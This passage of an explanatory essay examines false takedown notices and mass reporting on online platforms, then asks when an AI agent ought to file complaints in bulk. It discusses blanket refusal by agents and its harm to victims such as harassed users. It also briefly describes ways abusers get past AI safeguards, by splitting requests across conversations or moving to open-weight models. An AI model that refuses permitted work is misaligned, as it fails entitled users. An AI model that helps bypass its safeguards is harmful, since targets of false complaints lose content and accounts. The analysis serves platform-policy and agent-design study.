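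Neither Google nor YouTube shows how well suspensions work. YouTube says it terminates "tens of thousands" of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but it doesn't say how many of those people come back. Google's policy forbids using an alias to get around a suspension, but Google can enforce this rule only if it recognises the alias.

Google doesn't seem to have announced any change to its handling of copyright notices since the Press Gazette coverage. The Misuse Policy is undated, so it may be older than the coverage. The October complaint from Helsinki Times suggests the problem continues.

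A limit on the number of complaints would at least slow people who are less careful with aliases. Link-Busters' reports to Google have levelled off at about 70 million web addresses a week, but *Google's Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70M Takedowns per Week* does not establish whether Google imposed a limit or Link-Busters reached its own capacity.

Limiting how many notices each sender can file would mostly restrict honest complainants. The seller in the Monitori case needed only three claims to remove a channel, while a publisher may have thousands of pirated copies to report. A better limit would apply to how often complaints can reopen a single page's case. Dias says attackers file several notices against one address, which can extend the wait for restoration from two weeks to a couple of months. Google could review all the notices about that page together. A later complainant might be the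 real owner, so new evidence should still get a new review.

### Coordinated reports

Meta and TikTok have acknowledged that people can use mass reporting as a weapon, but told the writers' organisation PEN America and its partner Meedan that it affects neither their moderation decisions nor their response times. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* contrasts those assurances with news coverage of cases in which mass reporting brought down posts and accounts.

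TikTok also said that it doesn't show moderators details of earlier reports or decisions, to avoid biasing them. This should protect a critic from a moderator who assumes that a video reported by 500 people must break the rules. But a moderator who doesn't know that four colleagues have already cleared a video may remove it. That risk disappears if TikTok lets only one moderator decide on each video, but nothing it told PEN America shows whether it does.

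Grouping reports about the same post does almost no harm to honest users. Ignoring people whose reporting looks suspicious harms them more, because people under attack often report in much the same way as attackers. Kristiana de Leon, a city council member in Washington state, sometimes reported one Facebook post several times because the form let her choose only one category at a time. The writer Elizabeth Ballou reported many people involved in harassment campaigns on Twitter, then noticed that the platform was notifying her of fewer and fewer suspensions. She wondered whether it had marked her as a "low-quality reporter". Nobody has shown that it had, but a system designed to catch mass reporting could easily make that mistake.

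### Reporting real abuse is already hard

PEN America and Meedan interviewed nearly two dozen writers, journalists, creators and experts, and tested the reporting process on five large platforms. Reporting abuse on Facebook could take up to six clicks. Corry Will, who makes science videos, largely stopped reporting during a wave of harassment because restricting the accounts worked better. Many of the interviews date from 2021, and the sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

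Others didn't report because they couldn't explain what was wrong with a post. Will gave the example of a number that refers to suicide rates among transgender people, which looks like any other number to a moderator who doesn't know the reference. An interviewee in Lebanon had reported pictures of two closeted men kissing that were posted without consent. The danger to the men was serious, but the interviewee thought moderators unfamiliar with the country wouldn't recognise it.

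PEN America wants platforms to let people add context and report many posts at once. It accepts that bulk reporting would also help attackers, and suggests capping the number of posts in a report or enabling the feature only when software detects an onslaught. The second idea seems better for someone receiving hundreds of threats, if the software detects the attack.

### Telling the target first

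AdGuard needed only one email to Archive.today to discover that the complaint against the site was misleading. Automattic says it tells users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it.

Google warns publishers about takedown notices through Search Console. Dias claims that Search Console misses about 80% of the notices when attackers file many of them, but he gives no data. Search Engine Journal advises publishers to search for their own headlines, watch for sudden drops in traffic to a page and look up their domain in Lumen's archive. A large newsroom can assign someone to do this, but a blogger probably won't make these checks.

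If a platform warned a newspaper a day before delisting an article, an honest photographer who had complained about a picture in it would face one more day of unauthorised use. In other cases a warning is dangerous, because the operator of a phishing site can use the extra day to steal more passwords, and an abusive former partner can use it to copy intimate pictures elsewhere.

The warning must also leave out the complainant's details wherever the law allows. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, once filed a copyright notice because harassers were using photographs of her baby. Twitter passed her private information to the harassers, according to PEN America. More recently, Google planned to show website owners the text of spam reports about them, including any names in it. The search consultant Glenn Gabe warned that a person could file a report under someone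 else's name, according to PPC Land. Google reversed the policy.

### Publishing the notices

Lumen publishes the notices that Google sends it, with personal details redacted. Google also puts a line linking to the notice at the bottom of the affected search results.

The Lumen archive has probably done more than any other safeguard to expose organised abuse. Tewari's study depended on it, as did Qurium's work on Eliminalia and the discovery of 180 notices with the same odd phrase. But Lumen publishes notices after the removal, and someone has to search them for signs of abuse. Search Engine Journal points out that an entry doesn't prove that the claim was valid or that the company acted on it.

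Some complainants object to having their notices published. A content protection organisation once asked Google to delist copies of a client's own removal requests, and Google refused. Copyright owners have some reason to worry, because people can use the published notices to find pirated films. Lumen could delay publishing the exact web addresses while still naming the sender. But the public shouldn't be able to browse complaints about intimate images at all.

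### What a good filter does to honest people

Companies can use software to decide which complaints need a closer look. If false complaints are rare, even an accurate filter will hold more valid complaints than false ones. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 complaints, of which 1% are false, and its filter catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly holds 2% of the valid ones. It would hold 9,000 false complaints and 19,800 valid ones.

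| | Filed | Held | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| False complaints | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid complaints | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 | 971,200 |

The filter stops 90% of the false complaints, but 69% of the complaints it holds are valid. If the company rejects everything the filter holds, it turns away 19,800 valid complaints. If staff instead spend five minutes reviewing each held complaint, the work takes 2,400 hours, compared with over 83,000 hours to review all one million complaints.

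The error rate for small complainants may also be much higher than the overall 2%. Suppose that 900,000 of the valid complaints come from trusted firms whose notices skip the filter, and that all 19,800 errors fall on the remaining 90,000. The filter then holds 22% of the valid complaints from everyone else, including a photographer who files two notices a year. If the filter holds her complaint, a shop can keep selling prints of her picture in the meantime.

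Even a few days' wait may be too long for a harassed person. If someone has posted her home address, the platform should hide the post first and review it afterwards. Checking that the post contains an address takes seconds, and a critic can usually make the same point without one.

Dishonest senders can also try again. If each attempt under a new name has an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Software makes repeated attempts easy, while the photographer may give up after one. The company can reduce this advantage by treating a new complaint about a held page as part of the same case.

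### Extra care for news sites

The same filter performs very differently where false complaints are common. Suppose that half of 10,000 complaints against news articles are false. The filter would hold 4,500 false complaints and only 100 valid ones, so about 98% of the held complaints would be false. Nobody knows the real share of false complaints against news articles, but this is a good reason to check complaints about journalism more thoroughly than complaints about pirate sites.

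Courtney Radsch told Waugh that anyone filing a claim against a journalistic outlet should have to provide evidence of their copyright. This requirement would have made things harder for whoever sent the Press Gazette notices. Most photographers could meet it easily by attaching the original picture.

Deciding who counts as a journalistic outlet is harder. A list of established news domains could protect the sites that Clickout Media has bought while leaving out the volunteers of Channel 781. A company could instead go by the page's content, since an article that makes allegations about a named person or firm deserves a closer look wherever it appears.

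Donaldson says that, as of 2017, Google ranked a whole domain lower as more of its addresses were removed. This helps authors, because each notice against a pirate site makes its other pages harder to find. But false notices could also push down articles that nobody had reported. Google could protect sites with no history of piracy by waiting until the time for a counter-notice has passed before counting a removal against them.

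### Which reforms are worth the cost?

Radsch also wants limits on how many claims someone can file at once, public indexing of all notices, and enforcement of the existing penalties. Requiring deposits from claimants is another possibility. Each measure would affect both how many abusive claims succeed and how many honest ones are blocked or deterred.

| Proposal | Lawful material removed | Valid complaints refused, delayed or never sent |
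|---|---|---|
| Evidence with each notice | Less, unless the sender forges it | More, especially from people without documents |
| Limit per sender | Less from bulk senders, little change in targeted attacks | More from victims of large-scale piracy |
| Refundable deposit | Less, even from anonymous senders | More from people short of money |
| Stronger penalties | Less from senders whom someone can identify | More from owners afraid of being sued |
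| Public index | Somewhat less, as researchers expose patterns | Few more, if private cases stay out |

Public indexing looks like the best tradeoff, and Meta could start without waiting for Congress. Enforcing the existing perjury rule would also put little burden on honest people, because it applies to senders who lie about their authority. Radsch knew of no case in which prosecutors had used it against someone who targeted journalists.

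A deposit has a large advantage over a fine because nobody has to find the sender. If 99 out of 100 false complaints fail and the sender forfeits €20 for each, the sender loses €1,980 for every success. The platform shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from rejecting complaints. But an author reporting 500 pirated copies would have to deposit €10,000, and a teenager might not have a bank card. A deposit might make sense for unknown senders who want a news article removed, but it would be a terrible idea for people reporting intimate images or threats.

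Montti (2026) argues in *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* that the law leaves Google little room to act against false notices. He is probably right about requiring a deposit or extra evidence from every sender, since a company that ignored a valid notice that came without one of these could lose its safe harbour for that material.

The argument is weaker as a reason for not reading the notices. Automattic is subject to the same statute and rejects most of the notices it receives. Google's legal risk comes from refusing valid notices, so comparing Press Gazette's story with a Reddit post on another subject wouldn't have increased that risk.

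## When should an AI agent file complaints in bulk for someone?

An AI agent can check a complaint before any platform receives it. It can open every page the user wants to report and ask the user questions, while a platform's reviewer usually sees only a completed form. Whether an agent does this depends largely on the company that trained the model and on whoever built the agent.

### What the developers' rules cover

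OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) don't mention takedown notices or platform reports, but each has general rules that would prohibit some dishonest ones. OpenAI's current rules took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
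|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Bans harassment, intimidation and defamation | Bans harassing people or coordinating their harassment | Bans content that facilitates harassment or intimidation |
| Deception | Bans deceit, spam and impersonation | Bans fake personas, falsified documents and spam | Bans deceptive actions, spam and deceptive impersonation |
| Censorship | No specific rule, but bans interfering with people's exercise of human rights | Bans identifying content to censor for a government organisation | No specific rule |
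| Automated filing | Bans high-stakes submissions without human review, including legal ones | Requires a qualified person to review legal documents prepared for an individual to sign or file | Bans unsupervised automated decisions that harm individual rights, including in legal matters |

Using a backdated copy of an article or an invented law firm would break all three companies' rules on deception. The rules are weaker when a complaint is accurate and only the motive is bad. Anthropic's censorship rule would apply to the Cambodian official whose team looked for critics' posts that Facebook would also find objectionable, but its wording wouldn't cover a casino company that did the same thing.

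It is also unclear how much human review the rules require. OpenAI's rule covers submissions that "materially affect a person's rights", which seems to fit a takedown notice against a newspaper better than one against a fake bank page. Some security firms that use OpenAI's models already file complaints automatically in clear cases. OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners, but the policy doesn't make clear whether these firms need one.

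Anthropic's rule could be stricter for individuals than for companies. Under a literal reading, a photographer who asks Claude to prepare her takedown notices needs someone with relevant training or experience to review them, though she might qualify as the reviewer herself if she has filed notices before. The rule may not apply to a film studio that prepares its own notices, because it concerns documents prepared for an individual. Anthropic also exempts "carrying out a decision a person has already made", which might cover the photographer if she has already chosen which pages to report.

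Under Anthropic's rules, users are also responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools, and they may not use Claude to get around another service's terms. If a platform forbids automated reporting, an agent that fills in its reporting form anyway would break the second rule.

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In September 2025, the company added that agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and should minimise and disclose actions that are hard to reverse (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details on their own while controlling real-world side effects. An October 2025 version of the Spec gives spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error to avoid (OpenAI, 2025). The company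 revised the guidance on side effects again on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

For complaints, these principles would favour asking a web host to remove one page over asking a registrar to disable the whole domain. They would also require an agent to warn the user if a complaint could make the target lose an account.

No published test seems to measure whether agents behave this way when someone asks them to file complaints. The public evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

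A useful test would give an agent a list of pages to report, with some lawful pages deliberately included, and some of the users would lie about who they were. The test would count both the lawful pages the agent reported and the valid complaints it refused to file, because an agent that refused everyone would get the best score if only refusals of dishonest requests counted. The test could also reject several complaints in a row to see whether the agent kept filing.

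### Refuse, help or set conditions?

The case for refusing bulk filing by default is mainly that wrongly helping can harm someone who was never part of the conversation. That person can lose an article or an account, may have to give a hostile stranger their address to get it back, and will probably never be compensated. A user who is wrongly refused can still file by hand or hire a firm. The agent has also heard only the user's side. If a popular model agreed to file in bulk, cheap filing would become available to everyone at once, including people who would never have paid a freelancer €20. A flat refusal also doesn't require the agent to detect lies, so users can't get around it with a good cover story.

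But large companies already have matching software and bulk forms. If agents refused to file complaints in bulk, those companies would carry on as before, while a photographer or a harassed teenager would go back to filling in forms one at a time.

Others would say that an agent should help with complaints as it would with any other paperwork, because the law holds the signer responsible and the platform decides whether to act. An agent that judged the merits first would become another private censor, blocking complaints with less evidence than the platform has and probably no appeal. It would sometimes get fair use wrong, as judges do. A woman with a stalker would have to convince a chatbot before she could ask anyone else for help. People are also entitled to make complaints that turn out to be weak.

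This argument is less convincing because platforms don't always check complaints and courts don't often punish false ones. An agent may also do much more than fill in a form. If a user asks only for an article to disappear, and the agent chooses to file a copyright complaint, the false claim comes from the agent.

The third option is for the agent to accept most bulk requests but make the checks a careful legal assistant would make. Honest users can usually answer a few questions in minutes, and simple checks would have caught many of the known failures. A competent liar might still pass, and the questions delay honest users. This still seems the best of the three options, as long as the agent asks fewer questions when delay is dangerous and more when the target is a critic.

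### Conditions drawn from past failures

The user first needs a right to make the complaint. To send a takedown notice, the user must own the copyright or act for the owner, and the people who posed as Investigate Europe did neither. The agent should ask about this directly and raise points that an honest person may have missed. For example, if the user took the pictures as an employee, the employer probably owns the copyright. Platform reports are different, because anyone who sees a threat against someone else can report it.

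The agent should open each item shortly before filing and compare it with the rule the complaint cites. It should cite the rule that fits best, even if the platform acts faster on another one. Leaf Corcoran, the founder of itch.io, accused BrandShield of alleging fraud and phishing to get faster action.

Every statement in a complaint has to be true and the evidence has to be real, which rules out backdated pages and AI-made screenshots. A complaint can also mislead by leaving out context, even if every statement in it is true. The Chinese operators said they provoked Hui Bo into replying and then reported his replies. An agent that can see the whole thread should include the messages that came before the reported ones.

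Complaints should come from one identity and go through the platform's official channel. A person in danger can file through a lawyer or another representative where the rules allow it. If a platform suspends a user for bad complaints, the agent shouldn't open a new account to keep filing.

A person must read whatever they swear to, and clicking "approve" hundreds of times doesn't count as reading. The agent should make the reading easy, for example by showing each original beside the suspected copy. If someone approves 300 pairs in a minute, they haven't looked at them, and the agent should ask them to slow down.

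Criticism, reporting and reviews need extra care, because copying in them is more likely to be lawful and a wrongful removal also harms readers. The agent should take these items out of the bulk list and discuss each one with the user. It shouldn't refuse every such complaint, since newspapers sometimes print photographs without paying for them.

The agent also has to stop when rejections mount, which Enforcity failed to do on WordPress.com. An agent could send a small first batch, wait for the answers and find out why any complaints were rejected before continuing. Some rejections will be harmless, such as those for duplicate complaints. If the platform says the material is lawful, the agent shouldn't reword the claim or try the registrar instead.

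### 97 repositories named, 8,100 disabled

A valid complaint can still remove far more material than it should. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a file attached to a routine update. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice the same day. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub then disabled more than 8,100 repositories (online folders for software projects).

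GitHub publishes the notices it receives. According to Ars Technica, this one named a repository belonging to a user called nirholas and nearly 100 of its forks, linked copies made by other developers. GitHub explained the much larger number in a note on the published notice. The network had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. So Anthropic named 97 repositories but made a claim about thousands of others.

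Some of the disabled repositories contained nothing from the leak. They were forks of Anthropic's own public repository for Claude Code. PiunikaWeb describes one whose owner had only edited a "skill" (a set of instructions for the tool) and another that held only skills, examples and documentation.

Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the repositories it had listed, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that the final takedown covered one repository and 96 forks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and a colleague called it "a communication mistake". Anthropic said the repository it had named belonged to a larger network of forks, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally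 triggered GitHub takedowns*.

GitHub once tried to prevent this kind of mistake. In *A Better DMCA Process*, it told copyright owners that they would have to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ significantly from the original. But for networks of more than 100 repositories, GitHub now accepts a general allegation. This helps an owner who faces thousands of identical copies, but it also lets an owner make a claim against thousands of repositories without checking each one. Anthropic had some reason to know this, because in March 2025 GitHub applied the same rule to an earlier Anthropic notice and disabled a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

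The technology writer Gergely Orosz described the 2026 takedown as DMCA abuse and said it was illegal to file a notice against something that breaks no copyright. Under section 512(f), filing such a notice is illegal only if the sender knows there is no infringement, and nothing suggests that Anthropic knew. It had a valid complaint about the leaked code and nothing to gain from removing forks of its own public project, and there is no sign that it was trying to silence anyone.

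There is also no sign that AI prepared the notice. One of Anthropic's lawyers made the claims in it, so having a responsible person sign a notice isn't enough if that person doesn't know what the recipient will do with it. An agent filling in the same form should check any statement about "all or most" forks. It wouldn't need to open all 8,100, because if 5% of them were lawful, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one lawful fork. Nobody has published the number of lawful forks.

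### Do detailed complaints work better?

*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses AI to find new channels sharing pirated films and television on Telegram, a messaging service, then collects evidence and generates reports. Between February and April 2026, it found 802 such channels and another 299 linked to them. The researchers reported all of them to Telegram and also sent reports to 17 large US production companies whose work appeared there. These reports each gave the title of the pirated work, a screenshot, the links and a description of the post's purpose.

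Within two weeks of being reported, 524 of the 1,101 channels had become inaccessible. Telegram confirmed acting against 309 of them. The other 215 may have closed on their own, or Telegram may have removed them without telling the researchers.

Fourteen of the production companies replied. Four said the extra context helped them assess and prioritise the reports, and three asked for only the web addresses in future. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for companies that valued the context, compared with 12.7% for those that wanted only addresses.

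This is weak evidence that context gets more posts removed. Both groups had apparently received the same detailed reports and differed only in what they said they preferred. A company that welcomes detail may also put more effort into fighting piracy. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish causation.

The groups are also tiny, with four companies in the first and three in the second. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, meaning one that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups didn't differ. But if the test used one figure per company, as the medians suggest, an exact two-sided test would give a probability of 2 in 35, or 5.7%, even if every company in the first group had scored higher than every company in the second. The reported result therefore seems to depend on a one-sided test or on an approximation that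 works poorly with seven companies.

Five of the 14 companies asked for one batch of reports a day, because separate notices could overwhelm their analysts. These companies owned the pirated films and had good reason to want the reports. A platform's reviewers would probably be less patient, so an agent should group related items instead of sending each one as soon as it finds it.

### Four requests

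If a photographer asks an agent to deal with 400 online copies of her pictures, the agent should help. Suppose it opens all 400 pages and finds 330 shops and blogs using her work without permission, 40 sites that bought a licence from her picture agency, 20 pages that no longer show the image, and 10 news articles or reviews of her exhibitions. It would prepare notices for the 330, grouped by web host, and show her each original beside the copy. At ten seconds a pair, she could check them all in 55 minutes. The agent should discuss the 10 articles with her separately, because a review that reproduces a picture to discuss it may well be lawful. It should also tell her that the people she reports may see her name and contact details.

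Someone who has received 300 abusive messages needs faster help and fewer questions. Reporting them all could take 1,800 clicks, at up to six clicks each. The agent can read the messages so that she doesn't have to see them again, and save copies in case the senders delete them. It should report threats and posts of her address first. It can also explain coded insults that a moderator might not recognise. If the platform doesn't allow automated reports, the agent can prepare them for her to submit, but that leaves her with most of the clicking. Platforms could fix this by accepting bulk reports from people under attack.

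Some of the 300 messages may not be abuse. If she is a city councillor, 40 of them might come from residents angry about a vote. The agent should leave those out and offer to mute the senders. It can follow her judgement on borderline messages if it describes them accurately in the report, because a moderator will still decide.

If a restaurant owner wants 60 bad reviews removed, the agent should read each one and report only those that break a rule. One might give a waiter's home address. Several might repeat the same text from new accounts, a sign that they may be fake, and fake reviews can badly hurt an honest business.

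The owner may also insist that certain reviewers never ate there. A missing booking is weak evidence of this, because people often book under one name and post under another, so the agent should report only that the restaurant found no matching booking. The agent can help the owner reply to the other reviews, but it shouldn't claim copyright in a customer's photograph of the menu just because the copyright form gets faster results.

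An agent should refuse outright if a campaign asks for 500 differently worded reports about one journalist. The varied wording serves only to make one complaint look like 500 independent ones. Anthropic bans fake accounts and personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held, and OpenAI's and Google's bans on deception and spam should rule out the request too. The reports could also work, because each one gives the platform another chance to wrongly penalize the journalist.

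The journalist may still have broken a rule, for example by posting someone's home address. In that case, the agent can help the campaign write a single accurate report. It could also help a group explain to its members which rule a post breaks and where to report it, as long as the members read the post and decide for themselves. The Ethiopian TikTok users who organised against a man calling for rape had a good reason to report him, and they didn't need to pretend their reports were independent.

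### What the conditions can't prevent

An agent can't be certain that a user owns the photographs they upload, but it can ask for things that thieves rarely have, such as the uncropped file or other frames from the same shoot. It can also search for older copies under another name. If the user doesn't have the original, the agent should ask more questions rather than automatically refuse, because an honest user may have lost the phone it was on. Asking directly also creates a record that, if the user lies, could later help the target prove the false claim was deliberate.

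Refusals can do serious harm too. Suppose a former partner has posted intimate pictures of a woman on 40 websites. Under the Take It Down Act, each site's 48-hour deadline to remove them doesn't start until she has sent that site a request. If an agent refuses to help because the images are sexual, she faces almost seven hours of work at ten minutes per form. An agent should start on these requests immediately and ask only what the forms require. It doesn't need to look at the pictures, since she can confirm the web addresses herself. Checking so little makes false requests easier, but that risk is worth taking to get the images down quickly.

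People can also split a request across conversations. Someone running the campaign against the journalist could ask for five reports in each of 100 conversations, and no single conversation would look unusual. Anthropic bans the use of multiple accounts to coordinate malicious activity and monitors for violations of its rules. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and says repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the person's Google account. But to catch a split request, a developer has to compare many private conversations, including those of honest users. The platform that receives the reports can detect the campaign more easily because it can see that they all concern one journalist.

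Determined abusers can switch to open-weight models, as the Chinese operators said they had, and remove whatever conditions the original developer trained in. But many people will use whichever assistant they already have. A business owner who is angry about a review may give up when the agent explains that the review breaks no rule, or may settle for writing a reply. Removal firms that want accurate results have a reason to keep the checks on, because reporting pages that don't exist doesn't help their clients. The conditions would therefore probably prevent more mistaken complaints than deliberately false ones.
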